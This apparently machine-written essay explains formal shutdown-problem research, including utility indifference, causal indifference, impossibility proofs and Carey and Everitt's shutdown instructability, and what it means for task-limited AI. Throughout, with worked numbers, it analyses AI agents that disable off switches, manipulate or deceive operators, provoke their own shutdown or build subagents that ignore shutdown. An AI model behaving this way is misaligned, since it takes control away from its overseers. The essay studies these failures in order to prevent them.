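# What formal shutdown-problem results imply for task-limited AI

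## Task-limited AI and the shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) is the source of this wording. The problem goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the University of Oxford. It arises with agents that know people can switch them off and can influence whether that happens. Simple programs do not raise it. For example, DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero does not know about its off switch and cannot interfere with it, so whether it runs depends only on what people want.

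### Sovereigns and task-limited AI

How much the shutdown problem matters depends partly on the kind of AI people set out to build. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AIs into several "castes". A sovereign acts on its own in the world, pursuing goals that may lie far in the future. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. The two differ in how much say people keep while the AI works. Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 15* that even an AI doing an ordinary office job without oversight would count as a sovereign.

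Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI took up the genie under the name "task-directed AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI competent across most fields. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines it as an AGI that follows orders from humans, each limited in scope so that a bounded amount of effort and resources completes it. "Paint this car pink" is such an order, but "Make as many pink cars as possible" is not, because more effort always achieves more of the goal. An AI that carries out such limited orders is a task-limited AI. Its abilities need not be limited. According to an early version of the entry, kept in LessWrong's revision history, an agent could be a genie purely because it follows orders, however capable it is.

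The entry gives four reasons why such an AI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. First, it can ask its users questions before and during the work, provided it recognises ambiguous situations. Second, its builders can limit its powers. A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could, but an AI painting a car needs only enough power for that task, and its builders could in principle hold it to that level. Third, its tasks are limited in space and time, although this helps only if the AI does not keep rating the result higher the more effort it puts in. Fourth, telling an AI how to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other harm would be difficult, but probably easier than giving it a complete account of everything people value.

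According to the entry, choosing a task-limited AI over a sovereign might reduce the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a sovereign is much harder to build, while the researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a task-limited AI would be easier. A task-limited AI also creates more moral hazard, because its users face the temptation to misuse it for as long as they give the orders, whereas the builders of a sovereign face that temptation mainly during development.

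### Why the case depends on an off switch

None of the four reasons removes the need to be able to stop the AI, and in one respect a task-limited AI needs this more than a sovereign does. Thornley observes that an agent that always did what people wanted would need no special provision for shutdown, because it would shut down whenever they wanted it to. This is the appeal of value loading, which means giving an AI all the values it should act on. People who build a task-limited AI instead give it a description of a task and some restrictions, and leave out most of what they care about. If the description is wrong, the agent's goals may contain nothing else to correct it.

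Descriptions of even small tasks can fail to capture what the designer wants. Soares and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. One of the solutions used the circuit board's tracks as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby personal computers instead of generating its own.

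Asking the user questions would catch only some of these errors. Grace considers a genie that describes its plans in advance. The genie has to summarise, and if it is mistaken about its users' values but does not know where, it cannot point them to the detail that would alarm them. It would not help for the agent to discover the mistake either. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that maximises one goal and learns that its programmers meant to give it another. By default, it still has a reason to prevent the correction, because the change would be a loss by the standard of its present goal. The remaining safeguard is for people to notice that something is going wrong and switch the agent off, which they can rely on only if the agent lets them.

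### The three requirements, and corrigibility

Each requirement in the shutdown problem rules out a trivial way of meeting the others. A machine that does nothing never interferes with its shutdown button, so the definition requires competence. Thornley also argues for competence on practical grounds, since developers may choose to build useful agents that don't reliably shut down if the only ones that do are useless. The definition forbids the agent from causing the button to be pressed because an agent might score better by its own measure if it were off. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent could deliberately do harm so that its programmers would press the button.

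An instruction to shut down can be ambiguous. Suppose it arrives when an AI is halfway through constructing a building. Soares and colleagues point out that stopping all the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while dismantling everything would keep parts of the system running for hours or days. The formal work mostly assumes that the meaning of "shut down" has already been settled.

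Behind the shutdown problem stands the broader property of corrigibility. An agent is corrigible, in the sense that Soares and colleagues gave the word, if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. They list four traits as a minimum:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
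3. It tends to repair safety measures such as the shutdown button when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. It therefore creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

Shutdown is a crude form of correction, and Soares and colleagues chose it because it is small enough to formalise. They say they do not expect anyone to use their methods to install a literal button. The 2015 and 2024 theorems therefore cover much less than the full list of traits. They mainly address the part of the first trait that concerns turning the agent off, and they treat deception only as one way of influencing the button. Soares and colleagues do ask whether an agent would build successors that obey shutdown orders, but Thornley's three theorems do not cover successors.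 The theorems also leave aside whether an agent would repair a broken safeguard, be honest about matters other than its own shutdown, or let people rewrite its goals. A design could pass every test based on these theorems and still not be corrigible.

### Lotteries, preference and expected utility

The theorems characterise an agent by its preferences. An agent seldom knows exactly what an action will bring about, so it chooses between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with the probability the agent assigns to each. In Thornley's framework, each outcome is a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions from the agent's start to its end, and the probabilities are the agent's beliefs, which may be mistaken.

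Thornley defines an agent's preferences in terms of weak preference, which roughly means ranking one lottery at least as high as another. An agent strictly prefers lottery X to lottery Y if it weakly prefers X to Y but does not weakly prefer Y to X. It is indifferent if it weakly prefers each to the other, and it has a preferential gap if it weakly prefers neither to the other. Indifference and preferential gaps both leave the agent without a strict preference, but they can be told apart by slightly improving one option. A person who is indifferent between two banknotes of the same value will take whichever comes with an extra penny, while a person with a preferential gap between two careers will usually still have no preference if one pays a penny more.

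An expected utility maximiser is a more specific kind of agent. It gives every outcome a number, the utility of that outcome, and for each action it computes

EU(action) = Σ p(outcome | action) × U(outcome),

that is, each utility multiplied by its probability, with the products added up. It then takes the action with the highest total.

In an example with invented numbers, a robot has orders to fetch one cup of coffee. It scores a hot coffee at 10, a lukewarm one at 9 and no coffee at 0. It estimates a one-in-five chance that someone will switch it off on the way if it sets off immediately. It could disable the switch first, which would make delivery certain but let the coffee cool.

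| Action | Lottery | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | hot coffee 0.8, no coffee 0.2 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |
| Disable the switch first | lukewarm coffee 1.0 | 1.0 × 9 = 9 |

The robot disables the switch. With these scores, it would do so whenever it estimated the chance of a press at more than one in ten. Its utilities depend only on coffee, not on its own survival.

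The classic reason for modelling advanced AI as maximising expected utility is that agents which depart from this model waste resources by their own standards. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, spending time and energy without improving their position. Other agents can exploit flaws of this kind, and an AI able to modify itself would have a reason to remove them. Omohundro concludes that every agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility or else be open to exploitation. The theorems behind this conclusion establish less, because they supply a utility function only for agents whose preferences already satisfy certain conditions. One of these is completeness, which means that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent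 between them. An agent with preferential gaps violates completeness but need not have circular preferences.

### The default incentive to stay on

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the example of the coffee robot in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). He wrote that a robot sent out only to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve its purpose once it is switched off. Omohundro had earlier made the same argument about a chess robot, which plays no more games once it is off. He called self-protection a "drive", which *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines as a tendency that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the reasoning, though some members of his lecture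 audiences stood up, red in the face, to reject it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the argument a more general and careful form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Continued existence is one such goal. If an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios the agent could help achieve it by still existing, which gives it a reason to try to survive. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and he remarks that nobody has a drive to file a tax return even though doing so serves most people's goals.

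He also hedges the conclusion by saying that agents would care about their survival only "to some degree", and under a fairly wide range of conditions rather than all of them. Software that can copy itself might care little about any particular machine, so long as something with the same goals continues. That indifference would do little to help users shut it down, because an agent that gives up one computer after copying itself to another has not shut down in the sense they intended. Philosophers also dispute how widely the thesis applies, and Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to examine whether it is true at all.

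Bostrom's premise that the goal extends into the future can apply even to a task-limited AI, whose goals are soon achieved. Fetching a coffee is a short task with a definite end, but the robot in the example still gained by disabling its switch, because someone might press the switch before the coffee arrived.

### What an impossibility result establishes

Arguments about incentives show what agents will tend to do. An impossibility result is stricter: it lists conditions and proves that they cannot all hold together. The coffee robot provides a miniature case. Take the numbers in the table and four statements about the robot:

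- It chooses the action with the highest expected utility.
- It scores shutdown at 0, far below a lukewarm coffee.
- It is able to disable the switch.
- It leaves the switch alone.

Any three of these are consistent, but all four are not. A designer who insists on the last must give up one of the others, by building an agent that does not maximise, by changing the score for shutdown, or by putting the switch out of the robot's reach. The published theorems have the same structure with more general conditions. Thornley's theorems apply to a wider class of agents than expected utility maximisers, so abandoning maximisation does not by itself solve the problem.

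A result of this kind limits which agents could be both useful and safe to switch off, but it does not prove that no such agent can exist. Thornley argues that people can be no more confident that an agent will not manipulate its shutdown button than they are that it violates at least one of the conditions. He therefore proposes that researchers consider each condition in turn, asking whether it is feasible to train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable.

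The theorems' conditions concern the structure of an agent's preferences much more than the size of its goals, so an AI that fetches coffee may satisfy them as readily as one that runs an economy. Do the theorems then imply that an AI limited to bounded tasks is as hard to build safely as one given the full range of human values?

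## Utility indifference and its two failures

"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) contains the oldest of these theorems. It keeps an agent that maximises expected utility and tries to change the agent's utility function. Its best candidate, utility indifference, compensates the agent for a shutdown with exactly the utility it would have expected from continuing. This removes the plain incentive to fight over the shutdown button, but it leaves the agent with no reason to keep other machines obedient and gives it a new reason to press its own button.

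### The three-step model

In the model, the agent takes a first action, a1, then observes whether the programmers press the shutdown button, then takes a second action, a2. At least one of the available second actions counts as shutting down. For each first action, the agent assigns a probability to each observation, so it can foresee how that action will affect the chance of a press. It plans backwards, working out which second action would score best after each observation and then picking the first action with the highest expected utility, given those later choices. Deceiving the programmers, jamming the button and building a machine without an off switch are all first actions in this model.

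The design combines two utility functions. U_N describes the agent's normal work. It is the programmers' first attempt to specify what they want, and it may be wrong. U_S rewards shutting down. The model doesn't limit the scope of U_N, which could reward producing one pink car or as many as possible.

The aim is to combine the two into a single function, U, for the agent to maximise. U has to meet five conditions, which the paper calls desiderata:

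1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

### Why a fixed payoff for shutdown fails

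The obvious way to combine the functions is to score the agent by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does. Suppose U_S assigns a fixed payoff, c, to shutting down after a press and a lower payoff to continuing. On its own, U_S represents the same preferences whether c is 1 or 1,000, because stretching or shifting a utility scale does not change which option ranks higher. Once the two functions share a scale, c matters because the agent can compare the payoff for shutdown with the value of its work.

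In an example with invented numbers, working normally is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 0.5. The agent could also obstruct the button or provoke the programmers into pressing it. Either would leave less work done, so the outcome without a press would be worth only 9. Obstruction lowers the chance of a press to 0.1, while provocation raises it to 0.9.

| First action | Value if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
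|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Obstruct the button | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Provoke a press | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

Obstruction beats normal work when 8.1 + 0.1c > 5 + 0.5c, which is true when c is below 7.75. Provocation beats normal work when 0.9 + 0.9c > 5 + 0.5c, which is true when c is above 10.25. The agent works normally only when c is between these values.

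Soares and colleagues prove both halves in general. Theorem 1 shows that, for any first action that lowers the chance of a press but hinders the agent's work, a low enough shutdown payoff makes the agent prefer that action to working normally. Theorem 2 shows that a high enough payoff does the same for any first action that raises the chance of a press but hinders the work. However, the theorems do not define manipulation, since an action nobody would call manipulative can also lower the chance of a press. For example, an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent safe may reassure its programmers and so make a press less likely.

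The more work the agent loses by manipulating, the wider the range of safe payoffs the designer can choose from. If the agent loses k, and the probabilities stay as in the table, the safe payoffs lie between 10 − 2.25k and 10 + 0.25k. The range extends further below 10 than above it because the agent incurs this loss only if nobody presses the button, which is likely after obstruction and unlikely after provocation.

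| Cost of manipulation (k) | Lowest safe payoff | Highest safe payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.75 | 10.25 |
| 0.1 | 9.775 | 10.025 |
| 0.01 | 9.9775 | 10.0025 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

When manipulation takes no effort, the only safe payoff is exactly 10. Soares and colleagues choose this value, which is the most utility the agent could get from its work if nobody pressed the button. They note that a nearby value is good enough while manipulation takes a lot of effort, but that the payoff must get closer to 10 as manipulation gets easier. A more capable agent would presumably find easier ways to deceive or obstruct people, so the margin for error would shrink as the agent improved.

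Soares and colleagues doubt that adding penalties for deception and for blocking the button would deter manipulation. The agent would still gain from influencing its programmers, so it would have a reason to search for methods that fall outside the written definition of deception. They argue that people should not build a system that runs this search, even if the search would probably fail. They compare adding the penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster whose heating coil burns the bread.

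Even a payoff of exactly 10 would not stay right for long. The programmers cannot know in advance how much the agent will be able to achieve, and the amount changes as it works. If the agent wins a lottery that raises the value of its work to 1,000, it has a reason to prevent a shutdown worth 10. If a setback lowers the value of its work to 4, it has a reason to cause that shutdown. The payoff therefore has to change as the agent's prospects change.

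### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had earlier proposed making an AI indifferent to its own destruction. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI whose motives people do not fully understand, and a person ready to blow it up at the first hint of defection. By default, an AI that planned to defect would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If it were indifferent to the explosion, it would most likely leave them alone, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail.

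The method makes the AI indifferent to a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, and connects that event to the explosives. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes the same arrangement for an off button. Pressing the button sends a signal along a wire, and somewhere on the way a random event either lets the signal through or blocks it. The designers then change the utility of every outcome in which the signal gets through:

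new utility = old utility − average utility if the signal gets through + average utility if the event blocks it

Both averages cover outcomes with the same history up to the random event. After the change, the agent expects the same utility from either result. Armstrong proves that the probabilities of the results then don't affect the agent's decisions before the event, so its builders can make a blocked signal extremely unlikely. They must be able to alter the agent's utility function, but they don't have to understand it.

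*Proper value learning through indifference* compares the compensation to the price at which Gandhi would agree to become a mass murderer. That price would be the difference, judged by his present values, between the expected effects of Gandhi as he is and of Gandhi the murderer, so he would neither gain nor lose by the deal.

A cruder approach would make the AI believe that nobody will ever press the button. Armstrong objects that "nobody will ever press the button" is complicated to define in basic terms, and that planting a false belief in a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable and dangerous effects. Utility indifference instead changes the AI's values and leaves its beliefs accurate.

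Soares and colleagues adapt the idea to their three steps by adding a correction term, f(a1), to the shutdown utility:

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a1), if somebody does

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

The expression E[U_N | no press; a1] is the utility the agent expects from its work after taking the first action a1, given that nobody presses the button. The correction adds this amount as a bonus to make up for the lost work, so the agent gains nothing by preventing a press. The term with the minus sign is a penalty equal to the utility the agent expects from U_S, so it gains nothing by causing a press either.

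With the earlier numbers, suppose U_S awards 2 for shutting down. After normal work, the correction is 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent gets 2 + 8 = 10 if the button is pressed, the same as if it isn't. After obstruction or provocation, the correction is 9 − 2 = 7, and the agent gets 9 either way. The chance of a press no longer affects the comparison, and the agent does better with normal work, which yields 10 rather than 9.

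The agent still shuts down when it should (Theorem 3). The correction depends only on the first action, which the agent has already taken by the time it observes a press. The correction therefore adds the same amount to every second action, and the agent chooses the one that is best under U_S.

According to Theorem 4, the agent always prefers whichever first action has the higher E[U_N | no press; a1]. If nobody presses the button, the agent expects this amount from its work. If somebody does, a penalty cancels its expected shutdown utility, and it gets a bonus equal to E[U_N | no press; a1]. The agent's expected utility for a given first action is therefore the same however likely a press is.

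Theorem 5 shows that, until it observes the button, an agent built with Armstrong's method acts exactly like one that maximises U_N and is certain that nobody will press the button. Its actual beliefs can be accurate, but even if it expects a press with a probability of 0.99, this estimate doesn't affect how it ranks its first actions. Both failures of utility indifference follow from the agent acting as if no press will happen.

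Indifference also gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. Armstrong concedes that an indifferent AI may dismantle the button's mechanism if it needs the raw materials, so designers would have to combine indifference with more active measures. In the same paper, he also applies the correction to an agent that switches from one goal to another, which would cover a part of corrigibility that shutdown leaves out. His later paper, *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong, 2017), presents indifference as a class of methods for safely changing an agent's rewards or policy.

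### No reason to keep other machines obedient

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that will write the software controlling all the heavy machinery on a new construction project. It could make every machine halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button, but this would take a little extra time and computing power. An agent with the corrected utility function will devote no time or computing power to this, even if U_S assigns a large penalty to machinery that keeps running after a press.

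The following numbers, again invented, show why. Using obedient software means losing work worth 0.01. If somebody presses the button and the machines do not stop, U_S is −1,000.

| Software | U_N if nobody presses | U_S after a press | Correction f(a1) | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey shutdown | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Machines ignore shutdown | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

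The penalty term is meant to cancel whatever the agent expects from U_S, so here it also cancels the expected loss of 1,000. The agent therefore comes out 0.01 ahead with the disobedient machines, even if somebody presses the button. More generally, Theorem 6 shows that if one first action is better than another by U_N but worse by U_S, the agent prefers it, however small the gain and however large the loss.

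This does not make the agent hostile to shutdown commands. If obedient software took no extra work, the agent would be indifferent between the two versions. But obedience usually takes some extra work, and even a little is enough to make the agent choose the other version. The same reasoning applies to the agent's own code. As it acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites itself, it will not accept even a minor inconvenience to remain able to shut down.

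Arbital's *Utility indifference* attributes the problem to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, U_S. If the agent evaluates its future using the correction that will apply then, it expects a larger bonus to make up for any damage to shutdown, so it behaves as though U_S did not exist. If it instead uses its present correction throughout, it will disapprove of the corrections its later selves use, and its plans will be inconsistent over time.

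It is not entirely clear whether Armstrong's original version has the same fault. Soares and colleagues write that it avoids this failure but still makes agents act as if they had incorrect beliefs and accept bad gambles. But Armstrong, in his paper of the same year, lists the creation of subagents that lack the value-changing component as an open issue that a small adjustment might resolve. The later post *Corrigibility thoughts I* also notes that indifferent agents do not create corrigible subagents. Armstrong had reason to defend his own method, so his admission counts for more than his co-authors' brief remark.

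For a task-limited AI, this failure matters at least as much as the incentive to control whether the button is pressed. Putting up one building is a bounded task, but it still requires machines that somebody may need to stop quickly. If the agent writes their software, the people on the site depend on a shutdown feature that the agent has no incentive to include.

### A reason to press the button on bad news

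The remaining failure appears once the agent can observe something besides the button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent also sees the result of a coin toss. U_N assigns 10 to heads and 0 to tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can build an arm that will press its shutdown button if the coin comes up tails.

Watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The agent evaluates the arm using only the cases in which the button stays unpressed, as Theorem 4 requires. With the arm in place, those are exactly the cases in which the coin comes up heads, so the agent values building it at 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10 and builds it.

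The coin is still fair, and the arm changes only what the agent receives for tails. Tails would bring 0 without the arm, but now the arm presses the button on tails, and the correction raises the agent's total to what it would have expected without a press. That expectation is now 10, because the button stays unpressed only on heads.

This is consistent with Theorem 4, which guarantees only that the agent will not give up expected U_N, calculated assuming no press, to change the chance of a press. The arm raises that expected value from 5 to 10 by removing the bad cases from the calculation, so the agent would build it as long as doing so reduced U_N from its work by less than 5.

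The agent seems to gain more when the good outcome is rarer. Suppose a cautious plan always yields a utility of 6, while a gamble yields 10 one time in a thousand and 0 otherwise. If the agent adds a device that presses the button whenever the gamble fails, it values the gamble at 10 and prefers it to the cautious plan. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent could take wild gambles and cause its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

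An agent with an incentive to shut itself down can be dangerous if it cannot reach its own button, because it would need people to press it. Soares and colleagues point out that it might commit in advance to destructive acts whenever something goes worse than it could have, so that its programmers would shut it down in those cases. The agent also has a reason to remove anything likely to press the button after good news. U_N may not correctly measure what is good, so the programmers might be alarmed by a result that the agent scores highly, and the agent would then have a reason to change the programmers.

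Soares and colleagues compare this reasoning with evidential decision theory, under which an agent should take the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. The philosopher David Lewis criticised the theory in 1981 for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". An agent that builds the arm manages the news in this sense, because it arranges for bad results to occur only in cases it ignores.

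Correction terms are not the only cause of this problem. Arbital describes a design that gives U_N a weight of 0.75 and the shutdown utility a weight of 0.25, whatever the real chance of a press. Suppose an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then misses in every case without a press, so the plan scores well by U_N even though the asteroid is as likely to hit as before.

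### Whether a different correction could succeed

A better formula might conceivably avoid both failures. *An impossibility proof relevant to the shutdown problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that any such formula would have to give something up. The proof uses two conditions on an agent that should not care about some event, such as a press of its shutdown button:

- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions lead to the same probability of the event, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
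- **Weak indifference.** If one action has a higher expected utility than another supposing that the event happens, and also supposing that it does not, the agent prefers it.

Sane pure bets is one way to formalise the requirement that the agent otherwise maximises U_N. Weak indifference follows from one way to formalise the ban on preventing or causing a press, because an agent that violates weak indifference would sacrifice utility to change the chance of a press.

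The proof uses an example in which Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should not care which wins. The agent can bet on the result by sending a courier to one of the two countries. The courier argues for peace so eloquently that the country he visits has only a one-in-ten chance of winning. A successful bet pays 1, and the courier charges 0.1 to deliver a bet against the country he visits.

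| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose the agent is about to send the courier to Northland with a bet on Northland. Sane betting requires it to prefer a bet on Southland, because Northland will probably lose once the courier has been there. Sending the courier to Southland with that bet would save the fee whoever wins, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer that. But if the courier is going to Southland, sane betting requires the agent to prefer a bet on Northland. Sending him to Northland with this bet would again save the fee, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer its original plan.

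An agent that meets both conditions in every situation must therefore have circular preferences. The same construction works for any utility function that assigns different values to at least two outcomes. The agent with the correction term f(a1) meets the indifference condition and so cannot bet sanely. It would stake a fortune against a penny that nobody will press its button because, as Theorem 5 shows, it ranks the bet as though a press could not happen.

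The proof leaves room for agents that violate one of the conditions without doing harm. *An impossibility proof relevant to the shutdown problem* recommends looking for such agents rather than proposing designs and being surprised when they fail. Some readers questioned whether indifference was worth having. One commenter objected that a corrigible agent should want to shut down if its users want it to. Another replied that this agent would then have a stake in what its users want, and could influence them by making them believe it was helpful. A comment on Arbital's entry makes the more basic objection that indifference treats the symptoms of lacking some form of intellectual humility, which nobody yet knows how to model.

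### What "otherwise" and "shut down" should mean

Soares and colleagues thought some form of counterfactual reasoning might stop the agent from managing the news. They expected obedient machinery to be a harder problem, because compensating the agent for whatever it loses under U_S is central to the technique. They also thought there might be no simple combination of U_N and U_S that meets all five conditions.

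Part of the difficulty lies in the conditions themselves. Keeping its machines obedient takes resources that an agent could use to increase U_N, so an agent that maximises U_N until somebody presses the button will devote nothing to it. The requirement to maximise U_N "otherwise" doesn't specify how much time and effort the agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Demanding obedience above everything else wouldn't help either, because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

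The model also assumes that the programmers can write U_S, which Soares and colleagues call unrealistic. If the agent runs on a single computer and has had little contact with the outside world, it could save its state to disk and turn off the power. An agent halfway through constructing a building has no such simple option. Arbital describes the desired behaviour as halting current tasks with as little further impact as possible and then staying inactive, but this is harder to write as a utility function. Soares and colleagues warn that any policy requiring the agent to dispose of dangerous materials seems open to what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which an AI satisfies the letter of an instruction but defeats its purpose.

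This weakens one argument for task-limited AI, which is that its builders could leave most human values out of the agent's goals. To stop safely in the middle of a large job, the agent needs some account of what people would regard as harm. That account may be much smaller than a full description of human values, but it still has to be right when people have decided that something else in the design is wrong.

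Soares and colleagues conclude that a solution may involve abandoning utility maximisation entirely, but they do not know what could replace it. Thornley's theorems also limit that option.

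## Attempts to repair indifference

An agent with the original correction term judges its work only by the cases in which nobody presses the button, and its actions can determine which cases those are. In the simplest repair, the agent works out what it could expect if something prevented the button from being pressed, whatever else happened, rather than what to expect given that nobody presses it.

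### Holding the button up

The two conditions differ because observing that nobody pressed the button gives evidence about the events that would have led to a press. Imagining an intervention that holds the button up gives no such evidence, because the button then no longer responds to its usual causes. The notation do(no press) denotes this intervention, and E[U_N | do(no press); a1] is the utility the agent would then expect from its work after the first action a1.

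In the coin toss, U_N assigns 10 to heads and 0 to tails, and the agent can build an arm that presses the button on tails. If something holds the button up, the arm can't press it, and the coin still comes up tails half the time. Building the arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, so even a small penalty for building it would deter the agent. The agent also no longer prefers the wild gamble, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10 is worth 0.01 and the cautious plan is worth 6.

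However, designers have to apply the counterfactual to the whole calculation. Suppose they change only the correction term and keep the rest of the original utility function. With the arm in place, the agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the button is pressed and the correction raises the agent's total to 5, which is what it would have expected with the button held up. The arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, so the agent still builds it.

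| Rule | Watch the toss | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Original correction | 5 | 10 |
| Counterfactual in the correction term only | 5 | 7.5 |
| Counterfactual throughout | 5 | 5 |

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a version that applies the counterfactual throughout. They call it causal indifference and credit it to a 2016 post by Jessica Taylor. The agent maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)].

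The agent plans for two hypothetical cases, one in which the shutdown button is pressed and one in which it is not, and its actions cannot change the weight given to either.

The second term also gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown. In the earlier construction example, obedient software scores 9.99 + 0 = 9.99, while disobedient software scores 10 − 1,000 = −990. No correction cancels the penalty, so the agent writes the obedient software. The weight designers give U_S determines how much work the agent will give up to stay obedient.

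The agent still bets against a button press as recklessly as the original did, because such a bet always wins if the button is not pressed, and U_S does not depend on money if it is.

### What control requires of the human

A causally indifferent agent has no incentive to influence the button, but it may still influence the person who decides whether to press it. Carey and Everitt construct a small model in which an operator wants the agent to shut down half the time. The agent can earn a little extra reward by manipulating the operator first. A manipulated operator sometimes fails to request shutdown when they want it. Under both the original method and causal indifference, the agent manipulates the operator and then does exactly what the operator asks. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, while shutting down would have given 0.

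Their definition of control therefore covers the human as well as the agent. It has three conditions:

1. **Obedience.** If the human requests shutdown, the agent and any subagents certainly shut down. This must hold even in situations where the human would not in fact make the request.
2. **Vigilance.** The human requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they would do worse by letting the agent continue.
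3. **Caution.** Shutting the agent down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0, the level that counts as neutral.

Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it obeys, ensures that the human is vigilant, and is cautious. Without the caution condition, an agent could meet the other two and still make itself indispensable, so that even a well-informed human would never want to turn it off.

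A shutdown instructable agent provably gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. When continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human requests shutdown and the agent obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down gives an expected utility of at least 0.

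Drawing on Soares and colleagues, Carey and Everitt note that the original form of indifference gives an agent no reason to preserve equipment used only during shutdown, to make sure it receives the right instruction, or to avoid building subagents that ignore shutdown. They prove that it leads to a weak form of shutdown instructability, but only under strong assumptions, including that stopping is always safe and that an agent acting as if the shutdown button will not be pressed still leaves the human vigilant and itself able to obey. Causal indifference needs weaker assumptions because it is enough for some obedient course of action to exist, but the proof for it still assumes vigilance and caution.

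Carey and Everitt propose that the agent maximise its reward only among policies that satisfy all three conditions. This guarantees shutdown instructability if any such policy exists. But the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function, and anyone who could write that function down could build an agent to maximise it instead.

This result is awkward for people who choose task-limited AI to avoid value loading, because even if the task is small, a complete specification of control over the agent refers to everything the human cares about. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes that do not need the full function. An agent could explain the consequences of its plans, other AIs could debate them, and penalties for large or irreversible effects could make stopping safer. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short of their standard, which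 requires vigilance with certainty.

They also argue for keeping people in charge. They contrast shutdown instructability with "shutdown alignment", under which an agent stops whenever it should, with or without a request. Bostrom's sovereigns would be shutdown aligned if they had the right values. Such an agent needs less supervision, but it may not leave the human in control. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants from the distorted instruction, and does the opposite of what the user says. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, this chatbot would give them a utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. An obedient agent that ensures vigilance never leaves the user worse off than shutdown would, even after the user's preferences change, provided the user remains vigilant.

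### Agents that learn from interruptions

The repairs so far assume an agent that already knows what its actions are worth. A learning agent has to estimate this from experience, and interruptions can distort the estimates. If people often stop a delivery robot on one street, it may learn that the street leads to few deliveries and start to avoid both the street and the people who stop it there.

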